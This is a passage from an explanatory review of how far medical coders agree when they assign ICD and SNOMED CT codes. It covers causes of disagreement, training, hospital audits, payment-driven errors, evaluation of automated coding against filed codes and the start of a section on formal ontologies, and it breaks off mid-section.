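In *Automated vs. manual coding of neuroimaging reports via natural language processing* (2024), reviewers assigned ICD-10 codes to 645 phrases from reports on scans of the nervous system. Testern, Hestbæk and French (2015), in *The use of diagnostic coding in chiropractic practice*, compared 14 Australian chiropractors with a hospital-trained coder on 167 diagnoses of patients with neck or back pain. They used ICPC-2 PLUS, a primary care system that divides broad categories into more specific terms. Zhang and colleagues cite an ICD-11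 study by Eisele that measured agreement at two code lengths.

| Experiment | Coarser comparison | Finer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated vs. manual coding of neuroimaging reports via natural language processing* | All reviewers agreed on a code for 214 phrases (three characters) | 145 phrases (seven characters) |
| Testern and colleagues | 52% agreement, kappa 0.4 (categories) | 35% agreement, kappa 0.3 (terms) |
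| Eisele, cited by Zhang and colleagues | Alpha 0.67 (four characters) | Alpha 0.25 (all characters) |

Eisele's figures fall most steeply. In ICD-11, the later characters can include everything a coder adds by post-coordination, so coders have more to disagree about. The Chinese coders still reached 0.79 for complete expressions. Zhang and colleagues think differences in the statements, the training and the software may explain the gap.

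In the other two experiments, agreement at the finer level was about two-thirds of what it was at the coarser level. For the scan reports, alpha was between 0.39 and 0.55 with complete codes and between 0.51 and 0.63 with three characters, depending on which reviewers were compared. Most of the disagreement was therefore about which category to choose or whether a phrase needed a code at all, rather than about fine detail.

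Some distinctions in ICPC-2 PLUS make no medical difference. For example, it has separate terms for neck pain and "cervicalgia", a technical word for neck pain. Both terms belong to the same category, so a chiropractor and a coder who chose different ones would agree on the category but disagree on the term. The chiropractors also had more information than the coder, because they remembered their patients and the coder had only the chiropractors' forms. The chiropractors chose from a list of 254 terms, whereas the coder searched the whole system. Two chiropractors agreed with the coder on every category, but each had used a single term for all their patients.

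Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, designed a deliberately coarse system. They reduced ICD-10 to 115 groups, tested them on a tenth of their material, then merged or dropped some, leaving 105. Two physicians then sorted 26,980 lines from the diagnosis lists of Swiss general practitioners. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the groups and between 0.61 and 0.80 for another 28.

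Most of the groups are rare, so raw agreement would be misleading. For a rare group, kappa is close to the share of one physician's assignments that the other also made. This share was about 97% for high blood pressure and about 73% for soft tissue disorders.

A single group covered every kind of back problem, from scoliosis to non-specific pain, and its kappa was 0.93. The chiropractors and the coder, who had to choose among many terms for neck and back pain, reached a kappa of only 0.3. They also had different information and training, but it is clearly easier to agree that a patient has a back problem than to agree which one. However, data coded with the single group cannot distinguish scoliosis from non-specific pain.

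Broad groups do not guarantee agreement, however. Kappa was 0.95 for asthma but 0.75 for "other diseases of the respiratory system", a much wider group with a less obvious boundary. The physicians also disagreed about whether a line contained a diagnosis at all. They did so on 7% of the lines (roughly 1,900), more than for any single group of diseases.

### How the tests differ from daily work

The experiments suggest that coders agree most when they sort short statements into well-defined groups, especially for familiar conditions such as high blood pressure. They agree less when they have to make fine distinctions, combine several codes into one expression (post-coordination) or decide for themselves what to code. The evidence is strongest for the first two, because researchers varied the level of detail or the need for post-coordination within a single experiment. The evidence that freedom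 to choose what to code lowers agreement comes mainly from comparing the French records with experiments on shorter texts, which also differed in their coders, training and counting methods.

Physicians did the coding in several of these experiments. They know more medicine than most clinical coders but usually have less practice with the rules, so their disagreements may not be typical of a hospital's coding department. Professional status alone does not ensure agreement. The three commercial companies had some of the lowest agreement in these experiments, and the Chinese coders had some of the highest. None of the experiments gave the same records to a group of physicians and a group of professional coders, which would be necessary to measure the effect of professional training.

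Agreement could be higher or lower on live records than on test items. For the Chinese exam, trainers chose the statements from a collection of coding exercises, and the participants came from leading hospitals. During the pilot, coders used ICD-11 for 3.7 million diagnoses of real patients, and some hospitals reported that their coders had trouble finding the necessary details in the records. Zhang and colleagues warn that accuracy in practice could differ from accuracy in the exam. However, a coder at work can read the rest of the record and ask the doctor what an unclear phrase means, whereas Del-Pinto and colleagues' rheumatologists saw each line without the letter it came from.

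Only Chiang and colleagues had the same people code the same material twice. The other experiments measure how often coders differ, but not how often they would change their own answers if they coded the material again. The nine Chinese coders who left out the vasculitis may have forgotten it or thought the rules did not require it, and they would have written the same code either way.

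## Why coders disagree, and what has raised their agreement

In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) examined coders' disagreements one at a time to find their causes. The disagreements came from ASSESS CT, a European Union project that compared SNOMED CT with other terminologies as a possible standard for European health records.

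### Causes of disagreement in ASSESS CT

Two annotators coded the same 20 English extracts, each 400 to 600 characters long, from documents such as discharge summaries and autopsy reports. The project recruited physicians and final-year medical students as annotators, did not require SNOMED CT experience, and trained them with written guidelines and online seminars. Each annotator divided the text into chunks, words or phrases that expressed a clinical concept, and chose the smallest set of codes that captured each chunk.

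Two coding experts then produced the reference standard, which had 231 chunks. They could see the two annotators' codes, and looked for more precise ones even where the annotators had agreed. Both annotators matched the reference standard on 50 chunks (21.6%), only the first on 39, and only the second on another 50. Neither matched it on the remaining 92, although they had agreed with each other on 17 of these. The annotators therefore gave identical codes for 67 chunks (29%), and a quarter of those shared codes counted as wrong.

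Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on what the project accepted as a match. Correcting for chance can only lower an agreement figure, and exact agreement on chunks was 29%, below even the lowest alpha. The project must therefore have calculated alpha on some other basis, perhaps word by word.

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues compared each annotator's codes with the reference standard and sorted the differences by cause. A chunk could have more than one.

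| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | Typing errors; misread abbreviations |
| Guideline gaps | 38 | No rule on whether "blood pressure" is a finding or something to measure |
| Ontology issues (how SNOMED CT organizes concepts) | 22 | Separate concepts for malignant lymphoma as a disease and as abnormal tissue |
| Interface terms (the names users see when they search) | 22 | "Anxious cognitions" as a synonym for "worried", which is a different concept from "anxiety" |
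| Language | 9 | "Wounds on the left eyelid and chin", where one word covers two injuries |

One example of the human issues is the phrase "MVT qd", which an annotator coded as a daily multivitamin ("qd" means daily). According to Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues, MVT stood for the cancer drugs mitoxantrone, etoposide and thiotepa. The mistaken reading made sense of both words, and the extracts were often too short to give much context. But a researcher looking for patients who had received chemotherapy would have missed this patient.

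The blood pressure example comes from the instruction "Give the patient an NaCl infusion guided by the blood pressure". One annotator chose "blood pressure finding" and the other chose "systemic blood pressure", which SNOMED CT classes as an observable entity. An observable entity is something a person can measure, and a finding is a result. The instruction contains no result, so the observable entity fits better. "Blood pressure finding" is mainly a heading for more specific concepts such as "normal systolic blood pressure". Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues still thought that a third concept, the procedure of taking blood pressure, could also be defended. Their guidelines had no rule for such cases, and they noticed the omission only after the experiment.

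For "malignant lymphoma", one annotator chose the concept for the disease and the other chose the concept for the abnormal tissue that a pathologist sees under the microscope. Doctors use the same term for both, but SNOMED CT has separate concepts and links them by recording the tissue abnormality as the disease's "associated morphology". The annotators' codes did not match, although they probably had the same illness in mind.

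### Sorting the causes into slips, guideline gaps and ambiguity

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to carelessness, such as typing and copying errors. These are slips, as are many breaches of the guidelines. For example, one annotator coded "drug screening test" and "urine specimen" separately, although SNOMED CT has a single code for urine drug screening. But "human issues" also covers errors that rereading would not have corrected. An annotator who does not know what MVT stands for needs to ask a colleague or check the rest of the record.

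Some of the human issues were failed searches. The concept "chronic intractable pain" appeared in the project's browser only if the user typed an asterisk before "intractable pain". The annotators had learned to do this but sometimes didn't, and a better browser would have made it unnecessary. The physicians who coded eye cases with two browsers also agreed with each other more often when using one than when using the other.

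The ontology issues include both guideline gaps and ambiguity. "Malignant lymphoma" is a guideline gap because a rule to prefer diseases over tissue abnormalities would settle it. A rule would also settle "former smoker", which one annotator coded as "ex-smoker" and the other as "smoker" plus "in the past", although they did not disagree about the patient. "Significant bleeding" is ambiguous because the adjective doesn't specify how much blood the patient lost. In *Coding clinical narratives*, a talk on the same experiment, Schulz (2016) shows that one annotator coded the adjective as "significant", the other as "severe" and the experts as "moderate".

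Interface terms and language problems also cause some disagreements that are mistakes and some that are not. A coder who chooses "worried" for "anxious" may have been misled by a synonym, or may have thought "worried" described the patient better. "IV" can mean intravenous, type 4 or the fourth cranial nerve. The surrounding text usually shows which, so a wrong choice is a slip, but "IV" may be ambiguous in an extract that leaves that text out.

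Guideline gaps therefore probably caused more disagreements than the 38 labelled that way. Ambiguity is harder to count, because it explains only some of the 53 entries in the last three groups but may also have caused some of the 156 human issues.

### How much of the disagreement is human error

Human issues make up 63% of the entries in the table, but this share is uncertain. The annotators took no part in the analysis, so Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues had to infer the causes from the codes. They say they could not divide the human issues further without the annotators' explanations. Analysts who treat the reference standard as correct are likely to blame the annotator when they see no other explanation.

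Some disagreements had more than one cause, which adds to the uncertainty. At least one annotator differed from the reference standard on 181 chunks, but the table has 247 entries. If the team counted each cause no more than once per chunk, at least 66 entries are second or later causes of the same disagreement. For example, the chunk "Cranial nerve IX and X: voice normal, palate elevates symmetrically" counted as a human issue because an annotator had failed to find a code for the normal voice. It also counted as a guideline gap because there was no rule on whether to code an examination or its result. Fixing only one of these problems would have left the annotators in disagreement.

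The reference standard may also contain errors. One of Schulz's slides gives the abducens nerve as the correct code for "IV", but the abducens is the sixth cranial nerve and the fourth is the trochlear. The mistake could be in the slide or in the standard. The annotator marked wrong on the slide had chosen the abductor hallucis, a foot muscle with a similar name, which was a human error either way.

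Two beginners are also a poor guide to how often experienced coders make mistakes. The coders in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* were a primary care physician and a health informatics specialist, both with broad experience of terminologies. They chose different SNOMED CT concepts for 226 of the 972 categories. They attributed only 28 of these disagreements (12%) to human error and the other 198 to the content and structure of the two coding systems. Many of the 198 involved near-duplicate concepts, such as "tic (disorder)" and "tic (finding)".

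This is almost the reverse of the ASSESS CT result. The Swedish coders were also the researchers, so they knew the reasons for their choices, but they may have been lenient in judging their own mistakes. They also matched short category names, which are harder to misread than clinical notes. Human error probably accounts for a larger share of disagreement among beginners coding unfamiliar notes than among specialists matching lists, but neither experiment gives a share that applies to coders in general.

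### Disagreement without error

In ASSESS CT, an annotator could depart from the reference standard without misdescribing the patient. For example, recording an ex-smoker as "smoker" plus "in the past" is clumsy, but a reader would understand it. A study can measure disagreement by comparing the codes that two coders chose. To measure error, someone has to judge whether each code adequately represents the record.

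Del-Pinto and colleagues measured both for the two rheumatologists who coded diagnoses from outpatient letters. A panel of clinicians rated the rheumatologists' codes and agreed on reference codes for 102 diagnoses.

The two doctors gave identical codes for 73% of the diagnoses and matched the panel's code for 78% on average. But the panel rated 85% of the doctors' codes good and another 12% acceptable, a total that Del-Pinto and colleagues round to 98%. On entries with a single finding, the doctors agreed with each other 82% of the time and matched the panel 88% of the time.

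The error rate is therefore 22% if every departure from the panel's code counts as an error, and about 2% if only unacceptable codes do. The two doctors disagreed 27% of the time, but the panel rejected only 2% of one doctor's codes and 3% of the other's. Unacceptable codes can explain at most 5 of those 27 percentage points, so the panel must have accepted both codes in at least four-fifths of the disagreements.

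The panel may have been generous, since two of its members were judging their own work. One doctor matched the panel on 74% of entries and the other on 82%. If their departures from the panel's codes had been independent, the doctors would have agreed with each other on only about 61%. They agreed more often than that, possibly because the panel tended to adopt a code that both had chosen, or because the same entries were difficult for both.

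Del-Pinto and colleagues add that whether a code is adequate depends on its use, and that the panel had no particular use in mind. A general code for arthritis is good enough for a study of everyone with arthritis, but not for a hospital looking for patients with one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis. The 98% therefore shows that doctors found the codes reasonable as descriptions, but not that the codes are accurate enough for every purpose.

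### Written rules

If disagreement comes from guideline gaps, new rules should reduce it. The two Swedish coders tested this by dividing the 972 categories at random into three sets. After coding each of the first two sets independently, they compared their choices and wrote rules for the problems they found. Their agreement was 69% on the first set, 78% on the second and 83% on the third. The rise from the first set to the second was statistically significant, but the rise from the second to the third fell just short of significance.

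One of the rules gave diseases and findings priority over tissue abnormalities, with "malignant lymphoma" as its example. Another excluded concepts that serve only as headings. Under a third, if no single concept covered a category, the coders were to follow the order of the words. For "other disorders of kidney and ureter", they were to choose "disorder of kidney".

Disagreements fell from 100 in the first set to 54 in the third, and each set had 323 categories. Human errors fell from 14 to 3, while disagreements that the coders blamed on the coding systems fell from 86 to 51. Most of the improvement was therefore in the kind of disagreement that rules can address. The study had no comparison group that continued without new rules, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the discussions. The coders also wrote the rules themselves and knew exactly what they meant, so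 people who had only read the rules might have agreed less.

*Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* did not measure whether the rules made the choices more accurate. A rule can increase agreement without increasing accuracy. For example, the rule about the kidney and ureter makes everyone choose the kidney, so a patient with a disease of the ureter would have a code for the wrong organ. A rule to choose the ureter would have produced just as much agreement.

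*Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* reports a similar gain. Two annotators marked signs of common problems of old age in a pilot set of hospital documents, and then in a test set after the team had refined the annotation scheme. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.72 with detailed labels and from 0.76 to 0.82 with broader ones. Here, too, the annotators had more practice by the second round, so the refinements may not explain the whole gain.

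Preference rules do not always produce high agreement. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues point out that Andrews and colleagues had also specified which parts of SNOMED CT their three coding companies should prefer. Even so, all three companies chose the same core concept for only a third of the questions.

### A shared code-suggestion tool

Software can also make coders more consistent by showing them how others have coded similar text. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, tested such a tool with six coders and 602 items. All six coders were final-year medical students, though the paper calls them medical experts, and none had used the coding system, the Unified Medical Language System. It combines SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and many other vocabularies into more than three million concepts.

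Three students coded free-text criteria for admitting patients to clinical trials, and the other three coded items from structured hospital quality forms. At first the students had a 15-minute introduction and an ordinary search browser. They then had an hour of individual training and a tool that searched more than 300,000 coded items and suggested the codes earlier coders had used most often. They coded different forms before and after the change, but the two sets covered similar diseases.

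| Material | Alpha before | Alpha after |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text trial criteria | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| – all three coders used a single code | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| – at least one coder used several codes | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Structured quality forms | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| – all three coders used a single code | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| – at least one coder used several codes | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The improvement was clear for the free text but less certain for the structured forms, where the confidence intervals before and after overlapped. On the free text, agreement within each type of item changed much less than overall agreement. The main change was that the students used single codes more often, and the share of free-text items for which all three did so rose from 14% to 45%. This shift alone would have raised alpha from 0.19 to about 0.35, two-thirds of the total increase.

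Before the change, for example, one student combined several codes for the criterion "written informed consent", while the other two agreed on their coding. Afterwards, all three coded an equivalent criterion with the single concept "informed consent". Varghese and colleagues consider this close enough, though the coding no longer records that the consent must be in writing.

They chose not to assess whether the codes were correct, because they regarded the coders as experts and uniform coding as the main challenge. This is reasonable where the coding system has duplicate codes, such as "antidementia drug" and "antidementia agents". If everyone picks the same one, the data become more consistent and no less accurate.

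A shared tool can also make coders agree on wrong answers. Suppose two coders are each right on 70% of items, their errors are independent, and they never choose the same wrong code. They then agree on 49% of items. Suppose they get a tool that is also right on 70% of items, with errors independent of theirs. If both always accept its suggestions, they agree on 100% of items but are still right on only 70%. If each accepts the suggestion on a random half of the items, they agree on 62% and accuracy stays at 70%. The tool would improve accuracy only if its suggestions were better than the coders' own choices, or if the coders could tell which ones to reject.

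In Del-Pinto and colleagues' study, commercial coding software misread the abbreviation "RAD" in a note about a heart attack and blocked heart arteries as reactive airway disease, a lung condition. Two coders who accepted this suggestion would have agreed on the wrong code. A tool that ranks codes by how often people have used them could reinforce such an error, because each coder who accepts the wrong code makes it more likely to appear at the top of the next coder's list.

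### Whether training alone helps

Varghese and colleagues introduced the training and the tool together, so their experiment cannot separate their effects. The training included general advice to prefer single codes, and this advice could have caused much of the improvement without the tool.

The broadest evidence on training comes from linguistics. Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations*, combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies in which people labelled the meanings of words or transcribed speech sounds and intonation. Agreement averaged 81% in studies that trained their annotators (86% with intensive training, 75% with brief training) and 70% in those that did not. Experts and novices both averaged 81%. Few studies stated how they had handled training, and those that trained people intensively may also have had clearer categories or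 better instructions, so the difference between 81% and 70% may overstate the effect of training.

Studies that compared the same people before and after training, or trained people with untrained ones, had mixed results. In *Applying the behaviour change technique (BCT) taxonomy v1*, trainees learned to label the methods that health programmes use to change behaviour, such as self-monitoring. Their average agreement, on a variant of kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but the rise was not statistically significant, and agreement improved for only six of the twelve methods. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports a much larger effect among people who scored doctors' teaching. Their reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review,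 describes a study in which some of 21 physicians attended a 90-minute workshop before scoring students' examination skills. The trained physicians marked more strictly than the untrained ones, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's.

Training may work best when there is a definite rule to learn. *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing* compares the billing codes that trainee dermatologists assigned before and after a coding course. Errors in procedure codes fell from 21.9% to 3.7%. But the trainees chose the correct level of service, which determines the fee for the consultation itself, only 44.3% of the time before the course and 44.8% after it. This could be because a procedure code names something the doctor did, such as removing a mole, whereas the level of service depends more on judgment about how demanding the visit was. The course may also have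 taught procedure codes better.

None of these trainees were professional clinical coders. *Stroke clinical coding education program in Australia and New Zealand* describes a course for working coders. They knew more about coding strokes afterwards and were satisfied with the course, but a knowledge test does not measure whether they would assign the same codes to the same record.

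## Audits of routine hospital coding

An audit checks the codes that hospitals filed during ordinary work, whereas the experiments described so far used material that researchers had chosen. The auditors draw a sample of finished records, read each one and assign their own codes, ideally without seeing the original codes. They then compare the two sets and, where the codes differ, go back to the record to decide which is right and what went wrong.

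The error rate an audit reports depends on which cases are sampled. *Optimize Clinical Coding Through Data-Driven Insights*, published in the American health information managers' association's Journal of AHIMA, gives an illustration in which a routine audit shows 95% accuracy, while an audit of known problem areas finds errors in 30% to 40% of cases. National audits use random samples to estimate how often hospitals in general make mistakes.

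### Medicare records in the 1970s

The Institute of Medicine's *Summary and Recommendations*, published in 1977, describes an audit of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. A trained field team recoded hospital stays from 1974 at 71 hospitals. The Institute of Medicine's *Analysis*, a chapter of the same report, gives the results for 4,745 records. For the main diagnosis, compared to four digits, they were:

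| Outcome | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Medicare and the auditors had the same code | 57.2% |
| Codes differed, and the auditors' was right | 35.7% |
| Codes differed, and either was acceptable | 4.6% |
| Codes differed, and Medicare's was right | 2.3% |
| Codes differed, and neither was right | 0.2% |

The patient's sex and the dates of admission and discharge matched on more than 99% of records, so general carelessness in copying cannot explain the result. Agreement also varied by disease, at 97.3% for cataract but 49.7% for diabetes and 36.8% for chronic ischaemic heart disease (a long-term shortage of blood to the heart muscle). Patients with diabetes or heart disease often have several conditions, and most of the hospitals' errors on these records were in choosing the main condition. Agreement was higher when the patient had only one diagnosis.

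Many hospitals routinely reported whichever diagnosis came first on the record's front sheet. Others stopped reading the record too early. For example, a hospital might report code 560.9, a blocked intestine of unspecified cause, when a later page gave the cause as paralysis of the bowel, which is code 560.1. Better procedures could prevent both kinds of error.

The 4.6% of records on which either code was acceptable are closer to ambiguity. They make up about a tenth of the disagreements, and the auditors usually attributed them to an honest difference of opinion about which diagnosis was the main one. In an earlier Institute of Medicine audit of data that private companies had compiled from hospital records, such cases made up 10.7% of records and nearly a third of the disagreements.

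### The auditor is another coder

The Institute of Medicine also checked its own auditors in *Reliability of Field Work*. A consultant who had helped train the field team recoded 281 of its records without knowing the team's answers. She and the team chose the same main diagnosis for 75.8% of the records. In about half of their disagreements, Medicare had a third diagnosis. The sample overrepresented 15 selected diagnoses, so the 75.8% is not comparable with the 57.2% in the main audit, but it shows that two auditors with the same instructions often disagreed.

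The consultant and the team also disagreed about why diagnoses were wrong. In a quarter of the records where both rejected Medicare's diagnosis, they gave entirely different kinds of reasons. One might say that the hospital had picked the wrong condition as the main one, while the other said that it had chosen the wrong code.

If an audit treats the auditor as always right, the auditor's mistakes count against the hospital. Suppose the hospital is right on 80% of records and the auditor on 90%, their errors are independent, and they never choose the same wrong code. They agree on 72% of records, so the audit reports an error rate of 28% when the true rate is 20%. Rechecking the record should correct some of this, but the field team was judging its own work when it did so, and it upheld its own code about 15 times as often as Medicare's. That ratio may well have been justified, since the team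 had read the whole record and many hospitals had not.

Poor documentation can also make audit results misleading. If a doctor never wrote down that a patient had diabetes, the hospital's coder and the auditor will both leave it out, and the audit will count the coding as correct. If the doctor wrote something unclear, the two may interpret it differently, and the audit will count any disagreement as the coder's error. The auditor can't determine the patient's actual illness from the record in either case.

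Audits of hospital coding are hard to summarize in one number because their methods differ. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review by Burns and colleagues (2012) of 32 studies of discharge coding in the United Kingdom. Median accuracy was 83.2%, with a range of 50% to 98%. Most studies counted a code as wrong if any of its first four digits was wrong, but some checked only the first three, so the same coding could score higher in one study than in another.

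### Experience, hours and hospital in Calgary

Some of the variation could come from the coders themselves. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* (Hennessy, Quan and colleagues, 2010) examined 422,618 records coded by 59 coders at four hospitals in Calgary, Canada, between 2002 and 2007. It compared the 12 coders who had each coded at least 13,000 records with the rest, full-time coders with part-time ones, and the city's main referral hospital with the other three.

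They first counted what the coders had recorded, including diagnoses, procedures, complications and vague codes ending in 8 or 9. High-volume coders averaged 4.2 diagnoses per record and the others 4.3. Full-time coders averaged 4.4 and part-time coders 4.0. The referral hospital averaged 5.0, compared with 3.8 to 3.9 elsewhere, but it treated sicker patients.

Such counts do not measure whether the codes were right, so Hennessy and colleagues used a sample in which two nurses with coding experience had checked each record for 32 conditions. Agreement between the nurses and the coders, measured by kappa, showed no consistent pattern by volume, hours or hospital. This part of the study was much smaller, covering 1,292 records and 18 of the coders.

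The result leaves open whether experience matters, because privacy rules kept the researchers from learning how long each person had worked as a coder. A veteran who joined in the final year would have counted as low-volume. Most of the coders had completed a two-year college programme, and all worked under one management and rotated between hospitals. Hennessy and colleagues attribute the consistency to these arrangements. If they are right, differences in workload matter little among people with the same training, but the study had no differently trained group for comparison.

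The change over time was larger than any difference between groups of coders. The average number of diagnoses per record fell from 5.2 to 3.9 in five years, while the number of records coded each year rose by almost half. Local managers thought coders had stopped recording some minor conditions, although less detailed notes or healthier patients could also explain the fall. If the managers were right, the coders changed their practice together, and comparing coders within a single year would not have revealed the change.

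### Payment and errors in one direction

An audit can reveal such shared errors if the auditors do not share the coders' habits or incentives. Payment gives coders an incentive to err in one direction. Until 1983, Medicare paid hospitals for their reasonable costs, so the choice between two diagnoses had little effect on a hospital's income. It then began to pay a fixed amount for each stay. Software uses the codes to place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), whose weight reflects the average cost of such patients. The payment is that weight multiplied by the hospital's base rate. In 1983, one kind of heart valve operation had a weight of 6.85 and aftercare for cancer had a weight of 0.21.

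David Hsia and colleagues at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigated whether hospitals' coding errors now favoured the hospitals. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988) covers 7,050 records from 239 hospitals in the 1985 financial year. Specialists recoded the records and found that 20.8% of the stays were in the wrong payment group. Earlier studies had found that errors led to overpayment and underpayment about equally often, but 61.7% of the errors in this study led to overpayment. The errors cost Medicare an estimated net $308 million a year.

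Errors thus led to overpayment in about 12.8% of all records and to underpayment in about 8.0%. If errors would split evenly without a financial incentive, about 16% of records had ordinary errors and another 5% had errors that the incentive may explain. The ordinary errors roughly cancel out in a national total, but the extra 5% do not.

The figures do not prove that hospitals cheated. The HHS Office of Inspector General distinguishes "DRG creep", which is improper coding for profit, from "optimization", in which a hospital chooses the better-paid of two main diagnoses when the rules allow either. Optimization raises costs, but a coder who does this on an ambiguous record has not made an error.

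The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* repeated the audit with 2,451 records from 1988. The auditors did not see the hospital's codes and were instructed not to count honest differences in judgment as errors. The error rate fell to 14.7%, and only 50.7% of errors led to overpayment. On these figures, errors that led to overpayment fell from 12.8% to 7.5% of records, while those that led to underpayment hardly changed, at 7.2%. The two samples differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Adjusting for the difference lowers the original error rate to 18.4%.

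The nearly even split hid two opposite tendencies:

| Source of the error | Errors in the sample | Share that overpaid the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor wrote the wrong diagnosis or procedure | 227 | 43.2% |
| The billing department put the wrong diagnosis first | 96 | 66.7% |

Doctors had to sign a statement that their diagnoses were correct, and the HHS Office of Inspector General suggests that this made them cautious. Billing departments more often erred in their employer's favour. A researcher who looked only at the overall split would have wrongly concluded that both groups' errors were random.

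Payment can also influence diagnoses outside hospital billing. The US government pays private insurers more for Medicare patients with more recorded illnesses. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton estimated that patients in these private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Diagnoses have little effect on most payments to doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare.

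Coders with the same incentive can agree completely and still be wrong. Suppose a patient has a leg ulcer and cellulitis, the doctors mainly treated the ulcer, and cellulitis pays more when it is listed first. If a hospital teaches its coders to put the better-paid condition first, they will all list cellulitis as the main diagnosis, with 100% exact-match agreement and zero accuracy. A majority vote among them would confirm the error, and Dawid and Skene's method of estimating error rates would detect no errors. Someone with no stake in the payment would have to read the record to find the mistake.

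Insiders' estimates of coding accuracy may also be too favourable. In *Benchmarking variation in coding accuracy across the United States* (2003), 87% of the information managers who responded reported that fewer than 5% of their institution's records had errors large enough to change the payment group. Federal auditors had found a much higher rate, 14.7%, for 1988. Coding may have improved since then, but the managers may also have been lenient in judging their own institutions.

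Coding errors can be systematic even without a financial motive. In 1974, when Medicare still paid hospitals for their costs, its records overstated the number of admissions for diabetes and chronic ischaemic heart disease and understated admissions for most of the other diagnoses the Institute of Medicine examined. Habits such as copying the first diagnosis on the front sheet can also produce systematic label noise.

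### Filed codes as training data

Developers usually train automated coding systems to reproduce the codes that hospitals filed, and score them by how closely they do so. Most public research uses MIMIC, a collection of records from emergency and intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Motzfeldt and colleagues point to doubts about whether its codes should be the reference standard. Searle and colleagues, whom they cite, compared the codes with discharge summaries in 2020 and estimated that hospital coders had missed up to 35% of cases for some of the most frequent codes.

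Missing codes can make an accurate system look inaccurate. Suppose 100 patients have a condition, but the filed codes record it for only 65. A system that finds all 100 appears to have 35 false positives, while a system that misses the same 35 patients gets a perfect score. Training on such codes also teaches a system to repeat the omissions.

To avoid this problem, Motzfeldt and colleagues tested their system on MDACE, a set of 302 hospital stays and 52 sets of doctors' billing records from MIMIC in which people had checked the codes and marked the passages that supported them. Agreement on the hospital stays was very high, with an alpha of 0.97, but it was measured after the annotators' disagreements had been settled, so it does not show how often they would have agreed independently.

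Gan and colleagues argue that the usual tests also leave out much of a coder's job. Many researchers test their systems only on the 50 most frequent codes. In one version of MIMIC, these make up 34% of the codes assigned, and no hospital stay can be coded completely with them. Even the 800 most frequent codes are enough for only about 20% of stays. Limiting the codes can also change which system scores higher, as when a simple neural network beat a more elaborate one on the 50 codes but lost to it on the full set. Most tests also ignore the order of codes, which can determine the payment.

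Gan and colleagues recommend scoring automated systems in the same way as human coders, including by the share of stays for which every code is right. In two British studies, human coders got every code right for 54% and 67.5% of stays. None of six automated systems did so for more than 1.1% of stays in MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients. The newest of the six dates from 2022, so this result is weak evidence about current AI. The comparison also favours people, because intensive care patients tend to need more codes.

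Errors in the filed codes lower the score further. If a stay needs ten codes and the hospital has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, all ten are right for only 35% of stays, so a flawless system could not score above 35%.

Gan and colleagues also look at the share of codes on which a system and the hospital agree. The best system reached 44% on one version of MIMIC. They compare this with the 83.2% from Burns and colleagues' review and conclude that the system was about half as good as a person. This understates the system's relative performance, because the 44% covers every code for a stay, including minor secondary conditions, while the 83.2% covers only primary codes.

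They suggest that AI could be useful sooner as an auditor. After a coder finishes a record, a system would flag any code that it rated very likely but the coder had not assigned. This should work well for slips, because if a condition is coded in most similar records, the system can flag a record where a coder forgot it. It would work less well for conditions that coders routinely leave out, because a system trained on their records would learn to leave them out too.

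## How formal ontologies define medical concepts, and what they achieved

Coding rules, training courses and the notes under ICD categories use ordinary language, which different coders can interpret differently. A formal ontology replaces part of that language with axioms, which are statements in a logic with fixed rules of inference. Any two programs that apply those rules correctly will draw the same conclusions from the same definition. If these axioms could express the full meaning of a code, coders would only have to interpret the patient's record.

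### One definition, step by step

The woman with appendicitis had an emergency laparoscopic appendectomy, and SNOMED International explains how SNOMED CT defines this operation. The definition starts from a parent, "procedure", which on its own would also fit a blood test. The method "excision" narrows it to procedures that remove something, and the site "appendix structure" narrows it to appendectomies. The last two conditions are the device, a laparoscope, and the priority, emergency. With shortened names, the definition is:

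```
laparoscopic emergency appendectomy ≡
    procedure
    and method   = excision
    and site     = appendix
    and device   = laparoscope
    and priority = emergency
```

The symbol ≡ means the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Every laparoscopic emergency appendectomy meets all five, and anything that meets all five is a laparoscopic emergency appendectomy.

The language is a description logic, which defines classes of things by their properties and relations. SNOMED CT uses a deliberately simple one, EL++, which guarantees efficient computation, as *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT* explains. In *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders*, Ceusters and Pengput found only four constructions in disease definitions: "is equivalent to", "is a kind of", "and" and "has some".

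A full definition also groups the conditions that belong together. Suppose a surgeon removes the appendix and repairs a hernia in the abdominal wall in the same operation. Without groups, the definition would list two methods and two sites without pairing them, and a program could wrongly infer that the surgeon had removed the abdominal wall.

### What a program can work out

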